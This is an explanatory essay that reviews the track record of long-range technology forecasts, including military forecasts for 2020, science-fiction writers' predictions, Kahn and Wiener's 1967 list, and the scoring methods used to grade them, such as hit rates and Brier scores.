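# How judgmental forecasts of unprecedented technologies have fared

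## What a judgmental forecast is and how one is scored

A judgmental forecast rests on the opinion of a person or group rather than the output of a formal model. Examples include a physician's estimate of how long a patient will take to recover and an engineer's statement that fusion plants will sell electricity by 2050. A computer's projection of next month's electricity demand from ten years of past demand is not a judgmental forecast. Forecasters also combine the two. The textbook section *Key principles* (OTexts) describes a public medicines budget for which forecasters calculate most figures from past data but use judgment for newly listed medicines and the effect of new policies. People generally use judgment where past data are missing or irrelevant. *Qualitative Methods*, by Shah and Kirche, gives the example of a start-up whose product has no sales history.

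An unprecedented technology is hard to forecast because no earlier examples are similar enough to show how often such technologies succeed or how long they usually take to arrive. The electronic computer was unprecedented in 1940, as was genetic engineering in 1960. The people who want these forecasts are those who must commit money early. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, point out that a major weapons programme can take two decades from concept to first service, and the underlying science often takes another ten years. An army therefore has to guess what technology will be like in 20 or 30 years, whether or not anyone can do so well.

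### Base rates, and what it means to lack one

A forecaster of familiar events can start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. The reference class is the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar to the one in question. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrated both ideas with a mistake of his own, in an interview that appears in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023). He was on a team writing a new curriculum and asked a specialist how similar teams had fared. About 40% had failed, and the specialist rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The sensible forecast was therefore a chance of failure a little above 40%, whatever the team thought of its own plans, but Kahneman admits that he ignored it.

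A base rate depends on which cases one counts. *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, by Ryan Beck, who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, uses the example of US inflation early in the COVID-19 pandemic. By Beck's count, annual inflation had passed 5% in 15 of the previous 73 years but in none of the previous 30, so the base rate was either about 20% or zero. The logician John Venn recognized in the nineteenth century that every event belongs to indefinitely many classes. Choosing a class that more closely resembles the case at hand leaves fewer members to count.

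For a new technology, the closest reference class, earlier inventions of the same thing, is empty, but looser classes have members. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who ran the best-known forecasting tournaments, teaches forecasters to look for these looser classes even when an event seems unique, because "uniqueness is a matter of degree", as Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting* puts it.

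How far such a search gets is clear from Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*. The subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson asked what chance of success in the first year of trying each of four loose classes would suggest:

- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build gave anything from 1 in 300 to 1 in 50. Davidson lists 11 that succeeded, after a median of 75 years, and the lower figure allows for the failures that such a list leaves out.
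- Notable mathematical conjectures gave about 1 in 170. This class has the best data and the least resemblance to AGI.
- Technologies that transformed work and society are so rare that they only set a ceiling, at 1 in 130.
- Everything else that scientists were trying to build in 2020 set another ceiling, at 1 in 100, because a higher figure across the board would predict more breakthroughs than Davidson thought believable.

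Davidson found it hard to justify putting the chance of developing AGI in the first year of research below 1 in 3,000 or above 1 in 50. These limits imply a chance of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020, of about 0.5% and 12% respectively. Forecasters of an unprecedented technology therefore have base rates, but these are weak and far apart, and choosing among them is itself a judgment.

### The forms a forecast takes, and how to grade each

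In a paper in *Long Range Forecasting Methodology*, the proceedings of a 1967 symposium, Norman Dalkey of RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, described what forecasters were usually asked for: the date at which something would become possible, the probability that it would be possible by a given date, or the level of performance it would reach. A fourth form, the most common in popular writing, is a list of things that will exist by a certain year.

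A list of forecasts is usually scored by its hit rate, the share that came true. Deciding which ones came true, by a rule fixed in advance, is called resolution. Old lists seldom come with such a rule. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, who studied past forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and asks how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Even a clear rule involves a choice about what counts as a technology's arrival. Kott and Perconti counted a military technology as having arrived once a working system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in service even experimentally. TechCast, a long-running forecasting project that they describe, asks when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries, which can be many years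 later.

Forecasters can be lenient when they grade their own forecasts after the fact. The futurist Andy Hines helped write 107 forecasts for 2025, published in a 1997 book, and reviewed them in 2009. One was that energy use per person in advanced countries would fall to 66% of its 1990 level. In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, Hines marked it "on track" while conceding that it would not happen if present trends continued.

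Forecasts that give a date can be graded more finely. One method is to count a forecast as a success if the event falls within a window around the forecast year. A 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which Kott and Perconti summarise, set the window at 30% of the forecast's span on either side. A forecast made in 1980 for the year 2000 then succeeds if the event came between 1994 and 2006, but one made in 1980 for 1985 can be off by only a year and a half. A five-year miss would therefore count as a failure for the 1985 forecast but a success for the 2000 forecast.

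The alternative is to measure the date error, the gap in years between forecast and event. The signed error keeps the direction of the miss, so its average shows whether forecasts tend to be too early or too late. The absolute error ignores direction, so its average gives the size of a typical miss. If one invention arrives ten years after its forecast date and another ten years before, the average signed error is zero and the average absolute error is ten years. Neither average can include an invention that has never arrived, because it has no date error, and leaving it out makes the forecaster's record look better than it is.

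The natural way to score a forecast of a quantity is to measure its distance from the true value, but that distance is hard to judge without a comparison. A 1972 forecast quoted by Muehlhauser put carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so the error was about 10. Assuming no change from the 1972 level of about 327 would have given an error of more than 40. "No change" and "the trend continues" are both baselines, simple rules that a forecast should beat before anyone credits it with skill.

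Calibration, one of two measures for scoring probability forecasts, is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events to which someone gives a 70% chance, about 70% should occur. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) tabulated 85 rain forecasts this way for the US Weather Bureau. When the forecast chance of rain was below 20%, it rained 7% of the time, which is consistent with the forecasts. When the forecast chance was 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

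Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Someone who knows that 30 of 64 events will happen, and says 47% for each of them, is perfectly calibrated and has told nobody which ones to expect. The Brier score penalises this too. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − x)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, p is the probability stated for each, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect record scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. (Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores were twice as large.) In *The Brier score and its decomposition*, Kolassa gives an example in which the event happened in 30 of 64 cases. A forecaster who varies the probabilities from case to case scores 0.199, and one who always says 47%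 scores 0.249. Statisticians call the gain from telling cases apart "resolution", a second and unrelated use of the word.

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, saying 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while saying 100% gives 0.30. If the penalty were the gap itself, saying 70% would give 0.42 and saying 100% would give 0.30, so the forecaster would do better to claim certainty.

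### Two forecasters, five questions

The hit rate and the Brier score can rank forecasters differently. For example, two people in 1970 might each have judged whether five things would happen by 2000. Forecaster A says with certainty whether each will happen, as most published lists do, while Forecaster B gives probabilities.

| By the year 2000 | Happened? | A's forecast | A's squared gap | B's forecast | B's squared gap |
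|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket-sized mobile phones on sale | Yes | 100% | 0 | 90% | 0.01 |
| A birth after fertilisation in a laboratory | Yes | 100% | 0 | 90% | 0.01 |
| A cloned mammal | Yes | 100% | 0 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Fusion plants selling electricity | No | 100% | 1 | 60% | 0.36 |
| People on Mars | No | 0% | 0 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Average | | | 0.20 | | 0.15 |

If any forecast above 50% counts as a "yes", A was right on four of the five questions and B on three, so A has the better hit rate, 80% against 60%. B has the better Brier score, because B's two misses were on the questions where B was least confident, while A was certain about fusion and wrong. That one miss adds a full point to A's total, more than the 0.75 that all five of B's forecasts add to B's. Five questions are far too few to show who is the better forecaster, though, since A would have won on both measures if fusion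 power had arrived.

### Why a hit rate of 45% means nothing by itself

If 45% of the items on a forecaster's list came true, that is a dismal result for a forecaster who was sure of every item, but perfect calibration for one who gave every item a 45% chance. Most lists use words such as "likely" and "possible" instead of numbers, and assessors often drop even those words. Kott and Perconti turned statements of the form "it is possible, if research in one field goes well, that X will be available by 2020" into "X will be available by 2020", because they needed statements they could mark true or false.

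A forecaster's score also depends on how hard the questions were. Muehlhauser notes that anyone can build up a fine record by predicting that world population will exceed five billion. Tetlock could allow for difficulty when he scored experts on political questions, because each question had two or three fixed answers and a random guesser would get half or a third of them right. Lists of predicted inventions have no such baseline, because nobody knows what share of a random list of imaginable devices would have come true. Getting 45% right is impressive if that share is 10%, but poor if the items were already working in laboratories and 60% of such things normally reach the market. Counting correct predictions also ignores inventions the forecaster failed to list, which Kott and Perconti regard as a profound limitation of their own study and of the field. Muehlhauser looked for an evaluation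 of a large and varied set of forecasts over ten years or more that avoided these and other defects, and found none.

### Who has made these forecasts

Think tanks and the armed forces were the first to make these forecasts. Speakers at the 1967 symposium came from RAND, the Stanford Research Institute, the aircraft maker Lockheed, the electronics firm TRW and the US Navy. By then RAND had its own procedure for questioning experts in anonymous rounds, the Delphi method. Futurists wrote for a wider public and for corporate clients. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred likely inventions in 1967, and 18 large organisations paid for the project behind Hines's forecasts. Officers, analysts and journalists also made forecasts, and one of the five sources that Kott and Perconti graded is a novel. In recent decades, hundreds or thousands of AI researchers at a time have answered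 surveys about when machines will match people. Online platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold collect forecasts from anyone, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, credit such platforms with strong calibration on well-specified, short-term questions. They add that nobody has a track record on AGI itself, because it has not yet happened by an agreed definition. A 2022 tournament has provided the best chance to score both experts and proven generalists on the same questions, with baselines. It is the subject of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*.

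### Three readings of the record

People who have studied how these forecasts turned out disagree about the record. Some think long-range technology forecasts have done well enough to guide decisions about research. Others think the forecasts have shown little skill and far too much confidence, and that their successes were due largely to vague wording and generous grading. A third group thinks that, however accurate the forecasts were, the forecasters would mostly have done better by extending a measured trend at its past rate.

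Some of the disagreement comes from how forecasts are graded, and some comes from the use of different evidence. Forecasts of computing fared differently from forecasts of machinery. Studies also differed in whether they asked for dates or probabilities, and whether they consulted specialists or generalists with a proven record. Researchers have combined the answers by different methods, some better than others. The most recent scores come from forecasts of AI, where progress has been faster than most forecasters predicted.

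## The view that long-range technology forecasts do respectably well

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, two of the most confident defenders of long-range technology forecasting, were chief scientist and director of the US Army Research Laboratory when they published their study of military forecasts in 2018. Kott (2019) put the case to a wider audience in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*. Kott grants that many predictions have been laughable, such as the one attributed to IBM's president in 1943 that the world would buy about five computers. But Kott argues that when hits are counted as well as misses, predictions of military technology up to 30 years ahead are right "about 70-80 percent of the time". On this view, armies could use forecasts to choose which research to fund and to stay out of programmes that are bound to fail.

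### Forecasts of warfare in 2020

Kott and Perconti took their forecasts from five works from the 1990s that described war around 2020: an article in a news magazine, a think-tank report, the papers of a US Army planning project, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, and an adventure novel by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer. They extracted 81 statements, including one that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets. They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, purely naval and air systems, and anything too vague to grade, such as a "growing role of information".

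Ten senior Army scientists, each with 20 to 30 years' experience, graded the statements independently, using only public information. A technology counted if any country had it. Scores ran from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true", with partial credit between, and at least four people graded each statement. Where scores differed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view, giving more weight to the graders who knew the field best, instead of averaging.

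The average mark was 0.76, and 66 of the 81 statements (81%) scored at least 0.5. Kott and Perconti then asked a looser question. By their own judgment, 72 of the 81 statements (89%) named a line of research that had made significant advances and was still attracting investment. They repeated the result in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), a paper for the NATO Defense College, where they call the accuracy "respectably high, 76% or better" and recommend such forecasts to NATO's research managers.

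The forecasters did much better on information technology than on hardware. The 38 statements about sensors, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 200 tries, or about once in 30 if half marks count as failures. In a 2002 study of forecasts from 1967, Albright had also found that those on computing and communications did best, with about 80% correct.

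The forecasts were weaker on hardware partly because forecasters contradicted one another. The lowest average, 0.50, was for the nine statements about weapons that fire at targets in plain view. O'Hanlon predicted that no ground or air platform would carry a laser weapon, while Peters and the news magazine predicted aircraft with lasers able to destroy other aircraft. O'Hanlon and Peters also disagreed about electromagnetic guns. At most one statement in each pair could be true, so this category could not have scored more than seven out of nine.

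This is better evidence than most in the field because the forecasts came from several authors, nearly all had the same deadline, and the graders had not written them. But the study has no baseline, and nobody has worked out what an officer would have scored in 1995 by assuming that everything then in development would be ready by 2020.

Kott and Perconti cite one long-range result that can be compared with chance. In 1981 researchers drew up 18 scenarios for mental health care over the following 30 years. They expected nine to happen and nine not to, and they were right about 13. Someone tossing a coin would do that well only about one time in twenty. This suggests some skill, although 18 is a small number and the scenarios were about changes in health care, not inventions.

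### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

The other main evidence for this view concerns science-fiction writers. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had been arguing that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, and had warned against looking only at those who became famous for getting something right. Karnofsky responded with *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, for which he looked for people who had thought seriously about future technology but were famous for something else. He remembered that people speak of a "Big Three" of science fiction, looked up who they were, and chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein without considering anyone else.

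Fame may still have favoured foresight. A novelist whose imagined future soon looked silly was less likely to end up among the classics.

Karnofsky commissioned Arb Research, a small research firm, to do the scoring. In about eight weeks, Arb collected roughly a third of the three writers' nonfiction, searched it for predictions, and hired contractors to grade them as right, wrong, or ambiguous/near miss. Karnofsky's tables cover predictions with horizons of at least 30 years. Most had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

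Arb also rated how difficult each prediction had been when the writer made it:

1. It was already generally known.
2. It was the consensus of experts.
3. It was speculative but in line with a trend.
4. It went beyond the trend, or was oddly detailed.
5. It was prescient, with no trend to go on.

The table gives the share of predictions that came true. The first three columns of figures exclude ambiguous cases and near misses, as Karnofsky did, and the last column counts them as wrong. "Difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

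| Writer | All predictions | Technology only | Difficult | All, near misses counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 23 of 66 (35%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 129 of 325 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 19 of 67 (28%) |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw in 1964 that satellites would let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth, but in 1949 he had expected robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. Karnofsky thought Heinlein's record was "really bad", since several of his correct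 predictions were safe bets, such as that there would be no time travel.

Karnofsky concluded that the three were collectively mediocre but far from clueless, and that Asimov's half-right record was impressive for such unobvious predictions. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, gives Arb's own verdict: "They weren't great, but weren't terrible either." Karnofsky adds that people who forecast AI today put in far more work, weigh the arguments against their view and state probabilities, so they should do at least as well as novelists making casual guesses. Karnofsky agrees that past futurists were overconfident, but argues that this does not show they were unable to make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true.

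The difficulty ratings are not reliable enough for Karnofsky's argument. Difficult predictions should fail more often than easier ones, and Heinlein's did. But Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on the predictions that Arb rated difficult than on the easier ones, of which 42% of Asimov's and 45% of Clarke's came true. The easier predictions were supposed to be common knowledge, expert consensus or in line with a trend. Either conventional wisdom about technology was wrong more than half the time, or graders working decades later could not tell which predictions had been difficult. The samples are also small. Karnofsky's strictest category, difficult technology predictions with a definite date, contains six graded predictions by Asimov (five right), eleven by Clarke (six right) and one by Heinlein (wrong).

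### A harsher grading

Dan Luu, a software engineer, reached a much worse verdict the same year. He scored the predictions of futurists on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, taking each prediction as written. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting accelerating technological progress, got 4 of 59 right, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right, and the business futurist Patrick Dixon got 10%. Others on the list, including Alvin Toffler, had mostly made predictions too vague to score.

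For contrast, Luu graded some people who were not professional futurists. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions about computing in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years, and scored 50%. Luu also judged that Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s had a remarkably accurate picture of where the internet was going. Luu chose these people from memory because their records seemed good, and admits that this could bias the comparison. Luu argues that the futurists did worse because they applied one or two big ideas, usually exponential growth, to fields they knew superficially, whereas Yegge and the Microsoft executives knew their field in depth.

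Luu also objected to Karnofsky's use of Arb's grades, arguing that near misses are misses and that leaving them out raises the score. Arb had also graded some unfalsifiable statements as correct, such as Asimov's remark that society "may well" use the computer's ability to foster creativity to the fullest.

Luu's third objection concerned Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, which volunteers had graded in 2020. Karnofsky reported that 52% were outright false and that the false and "weakly false" together outnumbered the true and "weakly true" by almost three to one, but still rated Kurzweil's overall record between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu pointed out that these figures pooled the grades of volunteers who had each chosen which predictions to grade. When Luu averaged the grades for each prediction, only 3 of 105 came out true and 32 false, with the rest in between.

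Luu and Karnofsky disagree little about what happened. Their dispute over the Kurzweil figures is about arithmetic, and Luu is right that pooled votes do not give the share of predictions that came true. Grading explains some of the difference between their results. Counting near misses as wrong takes nine points off Asimov's score, seven off Clarke's and three off Heinlein's, as the table shows, and a strict reader would lower the scores further by excluding unfalsifiable hits. But Luu accepts that the three novelists would still score well above the futurists on Wikipedia's list. Most of the gap between roughly 30–40% and 3–10% therefore seems to come from the choice of futurists and the kind of prediction they made. Kurzweil dated his predictions, often only ten or twenty years ahead, while most of the novelists' predictions had no clear date.

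Karnofsky and Luu also judge forecasts by different standards. Karnofsky asks whether a non-obvious prediction has a fair chance of being right, since even a 40% chance of a drastic change is a reason to prepare for it. Luu asks whose predictions a reader can rely on, and by that standard a futurist who is usually wrong has failed.

Graders can differ widely on the same writer, as Heinlein's record shows. He predicted in 1949 that a continent-wide radar net, run by an electronic "brain", would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this as right, then changed it to ambiguous after a reader objected that it was a plain miss. In *Robert Heinlein’s famous predictions*, the novelist John C. Wright judged a list of Heinlein's predictions "both bold and accurate" on the whole.

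Using a language model as the grader does not settle such disputes. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a model grade one of Asimov's newspaper articles by Arb's rules. The model and Arb's graders agreed on seven of the ten predictions that both had picked out, and the model was generally harsher. Given that much disagreement on one article, a difference of a few percentage points between two futurists' hit rates is weak evidence that one forecasts better than the other.

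### Naming a technology and saying when it will matter

The main objection to the favourable reading is that forecasters get credit for naming a technology, which is easier than predicting when it will arrive or whether anyone will want it. *Futurism's Track Record*, an essay based on wide reading of old predictions, reports that past futurists were fairly good at predicting what would become feasible, but often expected it too soon and showed little ability to foresee its long-term social effects.

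The objection is most damaging to Kott and Perconti's figure of 89%, because their test sets no deadline. A field can attract money for decades without producing a working device. The rail gun, which fires projectiles by electromagnetic force, would probably have passed their test in 2018, when the US Navy was still developing one. The Navy cancelled the programme in 2021, after about 15 years and $500 million, because the barrels wore out quickly, the rate of fire was slow and ships could not supply enough power.

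The figure of 0.76 is more convincing, because the statements behind it had to come true by 2020. That deadline was still generous, since a device forecast in 1995 for 2020 counted as a success even if it appeared in 2002. Under Fye and colleagues' 30% rule, the same device would have had to appear between mid-2012 and mid-2027. By that rule, only 14% of forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded, against 38–39% of shorter ones. Kott and Perconti cite the 14% as much lower than their own figure, but much of the difference may come from what the two studies measured.

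A study of *Technology Review*, MIT's magazine, shows most clearly how much a score depends on what counts as success. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) examined the magazine's lists of ten emerging technologies for 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005, which its editors had chosen with the help of leading experts. The editors had promised that these 40 technologies would soon have "a profound impact on the economy" and change people's lives and jobs, so Funk looked up how large a market each one had by about 2015. Seven of the terms, including "mechatronics" and "untangling code", were too broad for anyone to have measured a market.

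Only four of the 40 had sales above $10 billion: data mining, power grid control, biometrics and distributed storage. Another eight had sales between $1 billion and $10 billion, seven had between $100 million and $1 billion, and 14 had less than $100 million. Funk also found eight technologies with sales above $10 billion that the magazine had never listed, even though successful versions reached the market only after 2003. Smartphones had sales of $400 billion, cloud computing $175 billion and tablet computers $60 billion.

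Funk blames the editors' practice of consulting university scientists, who tend to expect new technologies to come out of new science. Many of the names on the lists read like research disciplines ("glycomics", "metabolomics"). Most of the big successes came from companies that noticed how cheap and fast chips, memory and internet connections were becoming, and worked out what products this made possible.

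The study reports a hit rate of 10%, but Kott and Perconti's rule counts any technology that is on sale as a hit. Under that rule, at least 19 of the magazine's 40 technologies (48%) would qualify, because they had sales above $100 million. Funk's list of misses is also debatable. Two of the technologies he says were overlooked, the "Internet of Things" and cloud computing, are closely related to wireless sensor networks and grid computing, which the magazine had named.

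A forecast's grade also depends on when it is graded. Natural language processing, which the magazine listed in 2001, had a market of between $1 billion and $5 billion when Funk assessed it, and the field later produced chatbots such as ChatGPT. Funk responds that a forecast is of little use to a funder if it takes more than 10 or 15 years to come true. That cutoff is reasonable for an investor, but less so for an army that needs 30 years to develop a weapon.

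Military planners have a poor record over the shorter term. Lin (2026), in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, argues that US officials regularly expect too much, too soon from new weapons. Some of the causes are psychological, such as people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Others are institutional, since the armed services compete for money and programme managers who want funding have a reason to exaggerate. Enthusiasts called hypersonic missiles a revolution in warfare, but Russia, the only country to have used them in combat, has gained no decisive advantage from them in Ukraine, where defenders have shot many down.

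Lin chose cases in which officials or companies had made sweeping claims, so the paper cannot show what share of military forecasts fail. Nor does it contradict Kott and Perconti, because Lin endorses Amara's Law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. A forecaster who is too hopeful about the next five years can still be right about the next 25. Kott makes a similar complaint about the Army's Future Combat System, arguing that planners in the 1990s should have known it was decades ahead of the technology it needed. To stop it, they would have needed a forecast of when the technology would be ready, which a list of promising research directions would not have given them.

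Lin's example of missile defence shows how a forecast can be correct by Kott and Perconti's rule and still mislead a buyer. In 1961 the Army's director of research told Congress that no competent technical person he knew questioned any part of its planned system, and in 1966 the Secretary of the Army said that all the major engineering problems had been solved. The United States built a successor system, Safeguard, and opened one site, near Grand Forks, in 1975. A 1961 forecast that the country would have a working missile defence by 1975 would therefore count as fully correct, even though the government shut the site within months because it cost too much and might not have stopped a large attack.

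## The view that they show little skill and too much confidence

Missile defence also appears on one of the best-known lists of technology forecasts from the 1960s. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered "very likely" by 2000. One was a cheap and reasonably effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles. Judges later rated this forecast among the four worst on the list.

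Sceptics argue that forecasters like Kahn and Wiener had little skill and were much too confident. The evidence for overconfidence is stronger because, unlike skill, it can be checked without a baseline, and old lists of forecasts rarely have one.

### Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations

Kahn became famous as a nuclear strategist at RAND and in 1961 co-founded the Hudson Institute, another research organisation. He and Wiener put five years of the institute's work on the future into a book, *The Year 2000*. Kahn's biographer, who sometimes wrote with him, called it the most important work in futurology.

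Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities grade the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes how they did it. Working independently, they gave each forecast one of five marks:

1. "Bingo": a remarkable prediction that had come true.
2. "Okay": a good prediction that had come true.
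3. "Not Yet": a prediction that might still come true.
4. "Oops": just wrong.
5. "What?": short for "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the eight marks and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the forecasts passed. The rule was strict, since a forecast that seven judges marked "Okay" and one marked "Not Yet" would average just over 2 and fail, although a single "Bingo" would have rescued it. These were the items at the two extremes:

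| Best-rated forecasts | Worst-rated forecasts |
|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication, both local and worldwide | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Nuclear explosives for mining, excavation and power generation |
| Direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers | Cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence |
| Many uses for lasers, from measuring and welding to weapons | Human hibernation for hours or days |

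Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computers and communications were right, but no more than about half were right in any other field, including transport, health, materials, defence and aerospace. Albright argues that forecasters did better in computers and communications because the equipment was already becoming steadily better and cheaper in 1967, which gave them a trend to follow.

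The economist John Kay noticed the same split in a version of the list that Kahn and Wiener published in *Daedalus*. Outside electronics, very little of what they expected had happened by the end of the century. There were no personal flying platforms, undersea colonies, programmed dreams or artificial moons lighting cities. Kay thinks Kahn and Wiener went wrong by assuming that transport, materials, medicines and ways of living would keep changing as fast as they had before the 1960s. If he is right, they expected past trends to continue outside electronics too, and those trends slowed down.

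Other graders have reached different totals. Hines regraded Kahn and Wiener's list because Albright's figure was so much lower than the 67% or so that Hines had estimated for forecasts by himself and his colleagues. He judged that 49% of the list had clearly happened by 2000 and that another 25% had come close. In Power Line's *Annals of Inane Predictions* (2015), a political blogger recalls scoring the list at about one third, but the detailed analysis is lost. Rantanen (2007), a Finnish engineer and science journalist, counted only about 20 successes. Rantanen put lasers among the failures and unclear cases because people use them less than Kahn and Wiener predicted, while Albright's judges rated the same forecast among the four best.

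### How sure Kahn and Wiener were

Kahn and Wiener introduced the list by saying that for each item "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" of success before 2000. They added that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates".

On the harsher reading, they expected 90–95% of the innovations to happen. If they were 92.5% sure of each one and 45% happened, their Brier score is:

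0.45 × (0.925 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.925 − 0)² = 0.47

Someone who said 50% for every item would have scored 0.25. The result depends on who does the grading, but only a very lenient grader could make Kahn and Wiener look better than that:

| Grader | Share that came true | Brier score at 92.5% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hines, counting near misses as hits | 74% | 0.23 |
| Hines | 49% | 0.44 |
| Albright's panel | about 45% | 0.47 |
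| Power Line | about 33% | 0.57 |
| Rantanen | about 20% | 0.69 |

The kinder reading is that Kahn and Wiener agreed with 90–95% of the opinions they had collected, and that each opinion expressed only a "great likelihood". Muehlhauser suggests this might have meant a probability of 65–90%. If the probability was 65%, the score with Albright's grades would be 0.29.

Muehlhauser prefers the harsher reading because the same book has a second list, of 25 possibilities that Kahn and Wiener thought substantially less likely. They described these as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Taken literally, this means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If they thought everything on the main list was likelier than everything on the second, they must have given each of the 100 innovations on the main list a probability above 83%.

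That reading infers a lot from a casual phrase, and the minimum it implies is 83%, not 90%. Muehlhauser also notes that Kahn and Wiener denied trying to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, although the book contains many statements that read like predictions. But Kay quotes "almost certainly" from the *Daedalus* version, which fits the harsher reading.

The dispute is only about how overconfident the forecasts were. When 45% of the items on a list come true, giving them all the same probability scores worse than 0.25 if that probability is above 50%, and nobody uses "very likely" to mean less than 50%. At 83% the score is 0.39. For comparison, Muehlhauser cites a review of experiments in which untrained people answered general-knowledge questions and were right 70–80% of the time when they said they were 90% sure.

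Most of the excess confidence was outside computing. In computers and communications, where 80% of the forecasts came true, giving each one a 92.5% probability produces a respectable Brier score of 0.18. In a field where half came true, the same probability produces a score of 0.43. Kahn and Wiener may have understood computing quite well, but they also listed human hibernation as "very likely".

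### Whether a low hit rate shows a lack of skill

Defenders of long-range forecasting can reply that 45% might be a good result, since nobody in 1967 asked a group of informed people how likely they thought each of the 100 innovations was. Muehlhauser accepts this. Without such a baseline, the hit rate cannot show whether the forecasters had skill.

The reply is correct, but it does not answer the charge of overconfidence. Kahn and Wiener called the innovations very likely, and far fewer of them occurred than that implies. The reply also weakens the favourable reading of the record, because Karnofsky's hit rates for science-fiction writers have no baseline either.

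Even without a baseline, researchers can compare one kind of forecaster with another. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions Americans made in those years about new technologies and their effects. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it.

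If understanding a technology helped people predict its future, experts should have been right more often than non-experts. For a sceptic, their failure to do so matters more than the hit rate. But the two groups answered different questions, and the experts' questions may have been harder. Vague predictions are also difficult to grade, and careless or arbitrary grades would hide a small advantage. The total is generous because it includes predictions "in the process" of coming true, and a prediction without a deadline can stay in that category for decades.

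Wise also found that predictions of the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. This is to be expected, since a forecast about effects depends on both the invention arriving and people using it as the forecaster imagined. People who predicted that things would stay the same were neither more nor less accurate than people who predicted change, so Wise's results do not support the view that "nothing much will change" is the safe forecast.

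A smaller study, *The Book of Predictions Fifteen Years Later* (Tuerkheimer and Vyse, 1997), compared experts with professional psychics. Both groups had made dated predictions in *The Book of Predictions*, a 1981 collection. Tuerkheimer and Vyse graded all 93 predictions that the book's seven psychics made for the years to 1996, and 51 by seven experts. The experts had 8 full hits (16%) and the psychics 6 (6%), a gap that could be due to chance. When Tuerkheimer and Vyse also counted predictions that were partly right, or right but late, the experts had 35% and the psychics 14%, a gap too large to put down to chance. Asimov, whose record impressed Karnofsky, was one of the experts, and all three of his predictions failed.

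The experts therefore did better than people with no relevant knowledge, though their own record was poor. But the comparison is weak evidence of skill, because the experts made fewer predictions and mostly stayed within their own fields. One psychic predicted a railway tunnel between Dallas and Chicago by 1992, and a forecaster could do better than the psychics just by avoiding predictions like that. To measure skill, Tuerkheimer and Vyse would have needed both groups to answer the same questions.

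### Why old forecasts teach so little

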